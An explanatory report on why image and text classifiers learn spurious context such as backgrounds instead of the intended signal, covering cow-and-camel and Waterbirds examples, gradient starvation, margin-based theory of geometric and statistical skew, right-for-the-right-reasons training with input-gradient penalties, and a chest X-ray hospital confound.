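# When classifiers learn the context instead of the signal, and training them to be right for the right reasons

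## What does it mean for a model to learn the context instead of the signal?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might sort photographs into "cow" and "camel", or chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers collect examples with the correct answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's answers match, so nobody writes the rules by hand.

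A classifier often learns a different rule from the one its developers intended. If nearly all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a network can score very well by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Right-reasons training methods try to prevent this failure. People mark the parts of an input that should not affect the prediction, and the training objective discourages the network from using them.

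### What the labels leave open

The correct answer that comes with an example is its label. A network $f$ with parameters $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into a probability for each category, and a loss function $\ell$ compares those probabilities with the label $y$. With the usual choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct category, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

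$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

At each step of the search, the computer calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

This formula uses only inputs and labels, so it doesn't specify which pixels should justify the answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a network that has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Two rules with the same average loss are equally good under the formula, regardless of which features they use.

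### Cows and camels

The standard illustration is based on real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave pictures of cows to a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) turned the case into a thought experiment about cows in green pastures and camels in deserts.

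Suppose the training set has 500 pictures of cows and 500 of camels. Of the cows, 475 stand on grass and 25 on sand; of the camels, 475 stand on sand and 25 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" classifies 950 of the 1,000 pictures correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. If we swap grass and sand in every picture, the same rule gets only the other 50 right, and its accuracy falls to 5%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

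Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of the collected data that they set aside before training. This part has about the same mix of backgrounds as the rest. Of 200 held-out pictures, about 190 will show the animal on its usual background, so the background rule scores about 95% again. A rule that uses only the animal's shape and misjudges one animal in twenty, whatever the background, would also score about 95%, so this test can't distinguish the two rules.

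| Test pictures | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 95% | 95% |
| Held out from the same data | 95% | 95% |
| Backgrounds assigned at random | 50% | 95% |
| Backgrounds swapped | 5% | 95% |
| Only cows on sand | 0% | 95% |

A developer who looks only at the first two rows cannot choose between the rules. If the shape rule had been right 93% of the time, the background rule would have looked better.

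Terms vary from paper to paper, so this report uses the following definitions. The *signal* is the set of features that determine the label wherever the model is used, here the animal's shape. Papers also call these core or invariant features. The *context* is whatever correlates with the label in the training data without determining it, here the ground under the animal. A *spurious correlation* is a statistical link between context and label that holds in training and may fail in use. Arjovsky and colleagues emphasize time, calling a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in later data as it did in past data. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on the context and works only while the spurious correlation holds. The 950 pictures on the usual background are *majority examples*, and the other 50 are *minority examples*.

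Which features are signal depends on the task, and can't be determined from the data and statistics alone. *Navigating Shortcuts* notes that waterbirds really do appear on water more often than landbirds do, and that this correlation is spurious only because the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task were to sort the same pictures by habitat, the water would be the signal and the bird would be the distraction. A person has to specify the task, because a label alone doesn't show which one is meant.

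Real networks also usually combine features rather than follow a single rule, so "learning the context instead of the signal" is a matter of how much weight the context gets. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* that this problem can occur even when the signal is perfectly reliable and would be enough on its own.

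### Why a good test score does not settle the matter

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could separate the two classes, based on shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location, so it had learned the location rule.

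Held-out accuracy can even rise as a model relies more on context. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small images of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a cue that correlated with the type of garment: a coloured square in a corner, a matching kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. As they made the cue more reliable, the accuracy of ordinary training rose on test pictures with the same correlation and fell on test pictures with a random cue, most sharply for the square and the tint. Choosing a dataset or a model by its accuracy on the first set of test pictures would therefore have favoured heavier reliance on context.

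D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They found that networks that differed only in the random numbers used to start training could score alike on held-out data but behave quite differently on more targeted tests. Two such tests matter throughout this subject. A *shifted test* uses data with the link between context and label removed or reversed, as in the third and fourth rows of the table above. A *stratified test* splits the data into groups and scores each one separately. When there is one group for each combination of label and context (cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on sand, camels on grass), the lowest score is the *worst-group accuracy*. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy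 of 0% and an average accuracy of 95%.

Shifts also occur without anyone arranging them. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras at ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it at those sites and at nine new ones in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error still rose from 8% to nearly 20%, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between sites. To isolate one kind of context, researchers need data in which they control it.

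### The Waterbirds dataset

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made such a dataset, which has become the standard test case. They cut birds out of photographs, using the exact outlines that came with the collection, and pasted them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water scenes and 95% of landbirds appear on land scenes.

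Of the 4,795 training pictures, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water. Only 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough pictures to measure accuracy reliably on the combinations that are rare in training.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet50, in the ordinary way. It classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average is so high partly because they weighted each group by its share of the training data, where the two minority groups together make up 5%. With this weighting, a network could misclassify every minority picture and still average 95%.

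Not every paper uses that weighting, so averages from different papers may not measure the same thing. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, took the plain average over the balanced test set and got 93.6% for ordinary training, with 74.9% on the worst group. Worst-group figures also depend on when training stops. When Roder and Schweighofer removed all 240 minority pictures from training, worst-group accuracy fell to 33.4%. They also tested Qwen3-VL, a general model that handles both images and text, without training it on the dataset and with an instruction to ignore the background. It reached 86.5% on average and 70.6% on the worst group, so the test is not trivial even for a large general model.

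The dataset is still widely used. *SAGE* (2026), on generating extra training images, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), on licensing rules for AI providers, both use it as a standard benchmark. But it is artificial, and its context is always a background. Sagawa and colleagues also used two datasets where the context is something else. In one, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the context is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Ordinary training scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. In the other, the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the context is words such as "never", which tend to appear in contradictions in the training data. Ordinary training scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

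### Attribution maps, input gradients and masks

Shifted tests require somebody to already suspect the context and have data in which its link to the label is broken. Another way to look for shortcuts is to examine which parts of the input a single prediction depended on. An *attribution map* gives every input feature, such as a pixel, a word or an entry in a patient's record, a score meant to show how much it mattered. For pictures, the scores make a heat map that people can lay over the image. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) shows a waterbird on land that a network labelled a landbird with 97% confidence. In the attribution map for that prediction, the high scores are on the scenery.

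The simplest attribution is the *input gradient*, the rate at which the model's output changes as each input feature changes. Suppose a toy model computes a "cow score" as 0.2 times a measure of cow-like shape plus 3 times the greenness of the picture. If greenness rises by 0.1, the score rises by 0.3; if the shape measure rises by 0.1, the score rises by only 0.02. The input gradients are therefore 3 for greenness and 0.2 for shape, which shows the model's dependence on grass. In a neural network, the gradient differs from one input to the next, but the computer obtains it for all pixels at once, using the same kind of calculation as in training. Training measures how the loss changes with the parameters while the picture is fixed, whereas the input gradient measures how the output changes with the picture while the parameters are fixed.

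Such a map describes only how the output responds to small changes around one input. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, concede that input gradients can be uninformatively small when the input is far from the decision boundary, and Rao and colleagues warn that attribution methods in general often misrepresent the model they describe. It therefore helps to distinguish, as Dembinsky and colleagues do, between a map's *plausibility*, which is how well it agrees with what a person marked as relevant, and its *fidelity*, which is how well it reflects what the output depends on. A map that highlights the cow is plausible, but it has low fidelity if the network was using the grass.

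The person's marking is a *mask*. For a picture, it is a grid with a 0 or 1 for each pixel. Ross and colleagues write 1 where a feature should be irrelevant, so their mask for a cow picture would be 1 everywhere except on the cow. Rao and colleagues instead mark the object, using a rectangle, which is much easier to draw than an exact outline but includes some of the background. For text, the counterpart is the set of words that a person regards as justifying the label, which *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) calls a human rationale.

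### Right for the right reasons

Ross and colleagues call a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, but *right for the right reasons* only if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. The background rule for cows is 95% accurate on the original pictures but meets neither condition. The two conditions usually go together, but not always. Geirhos and colleagues point out that in medicine one may want a system that improves on human judgement, and such a system could generalise very well using a rule no expert would have offered.

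Their motivating case also comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. (Ross and colleagues retell it as a prediction of readmission, which was the subject of a separate study in the same paper.) One system, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. If hospitals had used the rule to send asthmatics home, those patients would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

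No held-out set of hospital records could have exposed this, since the same practice shaped all of them. A shifted test would have needed asthmatics with pneumonia who did not get intensive care, and doctors cannot ethically create such a group. That left medical knowledge as the only way to catch the problem. The team was sure its neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, so it chose logistic regression instead, a simpler model whose weights people can inspect. This model was clearly less accurate on one of the datasets, where it scored 0.77 and the networks 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk and 0.5 is chance. The team could easily have repaired the asthma rule, but it worried about similar patterns that nobody could see inside a network. Caruana and colleagues later suspected two in the same kind of data, for chronic lung disease and for a history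 of chest pain.

The case also shows a limit of masks. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair a readable model: delete the asthma term, or change its sign so that asthma raises the predicted risk. A mask that labels asthma as irrelevant can express only the first repair, although doctors know that asthma raises the risk.

Ross and colleagues proposed building the expert's knowledge into training by penalising input gradients wherever the mask marks a feature as irrelevant. The broader approach has many names. Dembinsky and colleagues call it explanation-guided learning, Rao and colleagues call it model guidance, and papers on text tend to call it explanation regularisation. *VisFIS* (2022), which deals with questions about images, calls it feature importance supervision, and *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses its own name for the approach as its title. When a person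 corrects the model's explanations in repeated rounds, the usual term is explanatory interactive learning. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises*, extend this work from explanations of single predictions to summaries of a model's overall behaviour.

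## Why does training pick up the context when the signal would be enough?

Ordinary training often picks up the context even when the signal is good enough, which is why right-reasons training is needed. This happens for several reasons, which can act together. The easiest to explain is noise in the signal. Reliance on the context is hardest to explain when the signal predicts every label correctly and is as simple as the context.

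### A noisy signal makes the context worth using

Suppose that, because of blur and foliage, the animal's shape points to the right label in only 90% of pictures, while the ground points to the right label in 95%. Suppose also that the two err independently given the label: among pictures of cows, a misleading shape is no more common on sand than on grass. When shape and ground disagree, exactly one of them is right:

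$$P(\text{ground right, shape wrong}) = 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$$
$$P(\text{shape right, ground wrong}) = 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.045$$

When the ground and the shape disagree, the ground is therefore right 68% of the time, so the most accurate rule always uses the ground's answer. That rule is 95% accurate, compared with 90% for the shape rule. The shape still affects how confident the best classifier should be (99.4% when the two agree, 68% when they don't), but it never changes the answer. If we swap the backgrounds, the ground rule's accuracy falls to 5% and the shape rule's stays at 90%.

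Forcing the classifier to ignore the ground lowers its accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures from 95% to 90%. The optimisation is therefore working correctly when it uses the ground, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

When the features are graded measurements rather than yes-or-no ones, training can pick up the context even if it is less reliable than the signal. Nagarajan and colleagues give an example in which signal and context each equal the label plus bell-shaped noise. The best rule is a weighted sum that gives the noisier feature less weight, so even a context much noisier than the signal gets some weight. As the noise in the signal shrinks to zero, the best rule approaches using the signal alone. This explanation therefore doesn't account for a classifier that uses the context in a clear photograph, where the shape determines the label.

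### Gradient descent learns simple features first

Networks use the context even when the photograph is clear, often because the context is simpler. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network on pictures that joined a photograph of an object to a handwritten digit. Either half was enough to identify the class, but the network relied mainly on the digit. In another test, they put a gold star on every picture of a truck and a black star on every picture of a plane. The star filled a 7-by-8-pixel patch of each 96-by-96-pixel picture, and the network relied on that patch alone.

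They also found a case that nobody had planted, in a network that judged whether people in celebrity photographs wore lipstick. The network was right on 90.79% of test pictures. When the researchers replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy dropped by only 3.66%. When they replaced the eyes instead, it dropped by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

They propose that each layer of a network comes to weight its inputs according to how strongly those inputs affect the output, as measured by the gradient and averaged over the training examples. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the learned weights and these averaged gradients was above 0.85. If the proposal is right, a feature that influences the output early in training gains more influence as training continues. The proposal doesn't explain why the simple feature is the one that gains influence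 first.

In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) studied the start of training in a two-layer network, which has one layer of intermediate units between input and output. They treated each example as the sum of a signal, a context and random noise. At first the network behaves almost like a linear model, and each feature's contribution to the output grows steadily. For the signal, the rate of growth depends on the number of examples in the class multiplied by the squared size of the feature. For the context, the number of examples is replaced by the number that pair it with that class minus the number that pair it with the other class.

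In the training set of 500 cows and 500 camels, the number for cow shape is 500. The number for grass is 475 − 25 = 450. Grass therefore takes the lead if its squared size is more than 1.11 times that of the shape. Write $p$ for the share of training examples in which context and label agree in the usual way, here 0.95. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition of the same form, with $\beta$ for the strength of a feature:

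$$\beta_{\text{context}}\,(2p-1) > \beta_{\text{signal}}$$

A strong context can thus come first even when it is the less reliable feature.

Yang and colleagues then ask how much of the signal the network has learned by the end of this early period. Their measure of simplicity is the noise-to-signal ratio $R$, the spread of a feature's noise divided by the feature's size. If minority examples make up a vanishing share of the data, the signal's contribution to the output on a majority example is at most about

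$$\sqrt{2}\,\frac{R_{\text{context}}}{R_{\text{signal}}}$$

If the context is ten times cleaner than the signal, the signal contributes at most about 0.14 towards an answer of +1 or −1. The researchers saw the same pattern in a small image network trained on coloured handwritten digits. For a digit that was usually red, the output depended almost entirely on the colour until the second pass through the data. However, the theorem covers only early training with a squared-error loss, so the network might still learn the signal later.

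### How an easy context slows the signal

Once the network has learned the context, whether it also learns the signal depends on how strongly the training examples still change its parameters. With the logarithmic loss, the strength of an example's effect is proportional to one minus the probability the network gives the correct category. An untrained network with two categories gives each a probability of about 0.5, so this quantity starts at about 0.5 for every example.

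Suppose the network then learns the ground and, quite reasonably, gives 95% to the label that goes with it. A cow on grass now has a pull of only 0.05. A cow on sand has a pull of 0.95, but only one picture in twenty is of that kind. The average pull towards the signal is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

which is 19% of what it was at the start. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derived the general factor, $4p(1-p)$. It is 36% when the context agrees with the label in 90% of examples and only 4% at 99%.

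*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It considers a class with two perfectly informative features, one that every member has and another that only some have. The common feature already accounts for the examples that contain both, so a trained network has little confidence in an example with only the rarer feature.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines the effect formally. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$, and let $z_j^*$ be the network's response to feature $j$ at the end of training. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

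$$\frac{\mathrm{d}z_j^*}{\mathrm{d}(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that strengthening the stronger of two coupled features makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. The proof covers two categories and a linear approximation to a very wide network.

It also gives an example with an ordinary nonlinear network of 500 intermediate units. The two classes formed curved clusters on a plane, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, though only by a gap of 0.1, the network used the horizontal position alone. Longer training, a different optimiser and standard measures against overfitting did not make it use the vertical position again.

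Qiu and colleagues measured the delay on artificial data whose complexity they could set exactly. Each input was a string of +1s and −1s. The signal was the product of one set of entries, and the context was the product of a smaller, separate set. Products of more entries are much harder to learn. The network took longer to learn the signal when the context was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. The correlation made little difference up to a threshold, beyond which the delay rose sharply. Even a context almost as complex as the signal caused a delay. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the network eventually learned the signal perfectly, even at $p = 0.99$. When data were limited, the delay resulted in worse final performance.

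LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out the whole course of training for one such problem. The signal is whether two particular inputs differ (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither input predicts the label alone, so the network has to combine them. The context is a single input that usually matches the label. Early on, both features grow at the same proportional rate, but the context has a head start that increases with the square root of the total number of inputs, $d$. Once the context gives the network large, confident scores on majority examples, the signal almost stops growing.

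They prove that accuracy then approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples, even with roughly enough data to learn the signal in isolation. The proof requires an extreme correlation, with the minority share shrinking faster than $1/\log d$ as the number of inputs $d$ grows. When they simulated training with a larger, fixed minority share, the weights on the context rose and then fell, and after about 500 steps several units began to learn the signal.

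For a simplified network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the signal then grows at the rate

$$2p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0.28 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.09 at $p = 0.99$, so the signal needs about three times as long to overtake the context in the second case. The evidence from both papers suggests that a simple context mostly delays learning of the signal, provided the data keep supplying minority examples. If the dataset is small or training stops early, the signal may never overtake the context.

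Networks do not always learn the context in a separate phase before the signal. Qiu and colleagues also used hierarchical features, in which learning an easy part helps with the next, and found that the network learned signal and context at the same time. This matters for remedies that identify minority examples by the mistakes a partly trained network makes.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

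Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when a network will move from context to signal. They compare learning with compressing the labels into as few bits as possible. To send somebody the labels of $N$ pictures, we could first send a rule and then send the corrections that it needs. The total cost of a rule is

$$L + N \cdot D$$

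where $L$ is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and $D$ is the average number of extra bits per label that it leaves to correct. With few examples the description dominates the cost, which favours a simple rule. With many, the corrections dominate, which favours an accurate one.

Suppose the background rule takes 100 bits to describe and a perfect shape rule takes 2,000. If the background rule is right 95% of the time, correcting its errors takes about 0.286 bits per label, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after 1,900 / 0.286, or roughly 6,600, pictures. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, that takes about 23,500 pictures.

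To test this on real networks, Marty and colleagues trained them to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below five, with colour as a simple context. They estimated each rule's description length from how quickly a network learned it. From these estimates they predicted the dataset size at which networks would switch features, then compared it with the observed size. The correlation between predicted and observed sizes was 0.976 across all configurations. The theory predicts an abrupt switch because it includes only rules that use one kind of feature each, but the networks switched gradually.

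More data did not always help. In other versions of the task, the researchers added small watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit did, but only for a network that had memorised many different patterns. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then shifted to the watermarks as the data grew further. A large dataset can thus stop a network from relying on a simple shortcut but lead it to learn a more complicated one.

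### A signal that is perfect and simple

All these explanations need a signal that is noisy, rare or harder to learn than the context. Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether ordinary training could fail without any such handicap, and limited themselves to tasks that meet five conditions:

- The signal predicts the label perfectly.
- The signal has the same distribution in training and in use.
- Signal and context are independent once the label is known (conditional independence).
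- The context takes only two values in training, $-B$ and $+B$.
- Signal and context occupy separate inputs.

Their theorems concern linear classifiers, which compute a score

$$h(x) = w_{\text{sig}}\cdot x_{\text{sig}} + w_{\text{con}}\,x_{\text{con}} + b$$

and answer "cow" ($y = +1$) if it is positive and "camel" ($y = -1$) if it is negative. The product $y\,h(x)$ is the example's *margin*, which is positive when the answer is right. The *max-margin classifier* has the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent on the logarithmic loss approaches it, up to overall scale, if training runs long enough and a linear rule can separate the classes.

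In the simplest such task, the signal is a single number equal to the label. The data then have only four kinds of point, corresponding to cows and camels on grass and sand. Any positive weight on the context raises the margin of majority examples and lowers that of minority examples by $w_{\text{con}}B$. To keep the minority margin at 1, the classifier needs a signal weight of $1 + w_{\text{con}}B$. Using the context therefore only makes the weights larger, so the max-margin classifier gives it a weight of zero, however strong the correlation. This implies that ordinary training should succeed, but real networks fail on pictures that seem to have the same structure. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this failure to two properties of training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

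### Geometric skew

Real animals differ in how easy they are to recognise. Suppose 1% of cows are half hidden, so that their shape measure is 0.2 instead of 1. The 475 cows on grass will include about five of these hard cases, while the 25 on sand will probably include none. The same goes for camels, with the grounds reversed.

A classifier that uses only the shape needs a weight of 5 to give the hard cases a margin of 1. Another classifier could use the ground for most of the majority and the shape for the minority, which contains only easy cases. With $B = 1$, the smallest weights that give every case a margin of at least 1 are 5/3 for the shape and 2/3 for the ground.

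| | Shape only | Shape and ground |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on shape | 5 | 1.67 |
| Weight on ground | 0 | 0.67 |
| Overall size of weights | 5 | 1.80 |
| Score, clear cow on grass | 5 | 2.33 |
| Score, half-hidden cow on grass | 1 | 1 |
| Score, clear cow on sand | 5 | 1 |
| Score, half-hidden cow on sand | 1 | −0.33 |

Both classifiers get every training picture right, and the max-margin criterion selects the one with smaller weights. That classifier fails only on the half-hidden cow on sand, which the training set happened not to contain.

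The theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues generalises this example. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest signal-only weights that give all training examples a margin of 1, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that do so for the minority examples alone. Geometric skew is the gap between the sizes of the two. For $B = 1$, and leaving out some small correction terms, the max-margin classifier satisfies

$$1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}} \;\le\; w_{\text{con}} \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_{\text{all}}\rVert}{\lVert w_{\text{min}}\rVert} - 1$$

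If the minority is tiny and easy to fit, the ratio under the square root is close to 0 and the context weight must be about 1 or more. Reversing the context then lowers a margin by about 2, enough to turn a correct answer with a margin of 1 into an error. If the minority is as hard to fit as the whole dataset, the ratio is 1 and the upper bound forces the context weight to zero. Between these extremes the bounds are loose. In the example above, where the ratio is 0.2, they allow any context weight from 0.11 to 4, and the true value is 0.67. Once the ratio exceeds a quarter, the lower bound no longer constrains the context weight.

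The argument depends on larger datasets needing larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues found this to be true for handwritten digits and small photographs, but they did not prove it. They suspect the reason is that larger datasets contain more of the rare, hard cases, as in the cow example.

They also checked the prediction on records of eating habits and physical condition, where the task was to tell lower from higher levels of obesity. In the original data, public transport use was almost uncorrelated with the label, and a max-margin classifier hardly used it. They then selected a training set in which transport agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The share of the classifier's weight on transport rose from 0.008 to 0.12. Its accuracy was 99.5% on test cases that followed the new pattern and 57.2% on those that broke it, although the other features were enough to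 classify everyone correctly.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also traces the problem to the preference for large margins. In the linear task it studies, the signal determines the label and the context adds no information, but a model trained in the ordinary way still depends more on the context than on the signal. This happens even when the model has no more parameters than it needs, so excess capacity can't be the whole explanation.

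### Statistical skew

Statistical skew arises even when the minority contains the same range of easy and hard cases as the majority. In the four-point task, the max-margin classifier gives the context no weight, but gradient descent takes a very long time to converge to that classifier.

At the start, all examples have the same loss, so the first step moves the weights along the average of $y\,x$ over the training set. For the context this average is

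$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p-1)B$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 1$, the push on the context is 0.9 and the push on the signal is 1. Later steps could correct this, but by then the loss on every example is falling, and the steps shrink with it.

For this task Nagarajan and colleagues solved the equations exactly, using the loss $e^{-y\,h(x)}$, which behaves much like the logarithmic loss. After training time $t$, with $B = 1$, the weights are

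$$w_{\text{sig}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) + \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$
$$w_{\text{con}} = \tfrac12\big[\ln(1+2pt) - \ln(1+2(1-p)t)\big]$$

The context weight rises towards a ceiling of $\tfrac12\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.47 for $p = 0.95$. Its relative importance declines only because the signal weight keeps growing logarithmically. The table gives the context weight divided by the signal weight.

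| Training time $t$ | $p = 0.6$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The general theorem covers any task that meets the five conditions, as long as the dataset has no geometric skew. Let $r(t)$ be the size of the context's contribution to the score divided by the size of the signal's. In simplified form, the theorem puts this ratio between two limits once training has run for long enough:

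$$\frac{c_1}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;\le\; r(t) \;\le\; \frac{c_2}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The two logarithms that contain $p$ are zero when there is no correlation ($p = 0.5$) and increase with $p$. Because $\ln t$ is in the denominator, halving the context's relative contribution requires roughly squaring the training time.

This is a weaker kind of failure than geometric skew. In the four-point task, the signal always has a larger weight than the context, so the classifier gets even the minority points right. It makes errors when the context is stronger in use than in training, or when the signal is unusually weak. If the context weight is 0.37 times the signal weight, a cow on sand gets the wrong label when its shape measure is less than 0.37 times the normal value.

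To look for the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues needed data with statistical skew but no geometric skew. They took 30,000 pictures of handwritten digits and made two copies of each, one whose context agreed with the label and one whose context disagreed. These 60,000 pictures were the control set. They then duplicated majority pictures until these outnumbered the minority 10 to 1. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the max-margin classifier unchanged. Even so, the network trained on the duplicated set was less robust to changes in the context than the one trained on the control set. A similar experiment with small colour photographs, using a coloured line as the context, gave the same result.

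### What the theory leaves open for deep networks

In the photograph experiment, the network trained on the control set was not fully robust either, although its data had neither kind of skew. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that other aspects of how neural networks learn also contribute to the failure. Their proof that removing both skews prevents failure applies only to linear classifiers on tasks that meet all five conditions. The margin is not well defined for deep networks in this setting, so they measured how far the weights moved from their starting values instead.

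Real data can also break the conditions in ways that are hard to see. In one experiment, researchers tinted nearly all their pictures of cats and dogs blue and about one in a thousand green. The tint had no correlation with the animal, but a deep network's accuracy fell by at least 20% when all the test pictures were green. The researchers attribute this drop to the difference between the blue and green channels, which contains an image of the animal and changes sign with the tint. Masking the background would not have removed this context, which occupies the same pixels as the animal.

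Learning the signal does not necessarily erase the context, either. Qiu and colleagues found that their networks split into separate groups of units for the signal and the context, and that the context units kept their weights after the network had learned the signal, especially when the correlation was strong. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw the same separation in their simulations. Neither paper proves that this separation must occur, but Qiu and colleagues do show why the context can persist. As long as the signal leaves the network with some uncertainty, a little weight on a correlated context still lowers the loss.

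Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that classifiers fail for more than one reason, even on the simplest tasks, so a remedy for one cause can leave another untouched. Repeating minority examples, for example, removes statistical skew but not geometric skew. Right-reasons training acts directly on the classifier's dependence on the context. In a linear classifier, the input gradient for the context is $w_{\text{con}}$, so a strong enough penalty on it pushes that weight towards zero, whatever made it large. In a deep network, though, a small gradient at the training examples does not guarantee a small one elsewhere.

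## Where has this been found, and how can it be detected?

Researchers have found shortcuts in medical networks, plant science models, and general image and text models. They usually found them by testing a model at another site, altering its inputs or examining attribution maps.

### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random X-ray without it, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of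 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia pictures came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from NIH, so this ranking usually places a random pneumonia picture above a random picture without pneumonia. This information is useless within a single hospital, where the network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH).

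To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the problem, the researchers built five datasets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the proportion of cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
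| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

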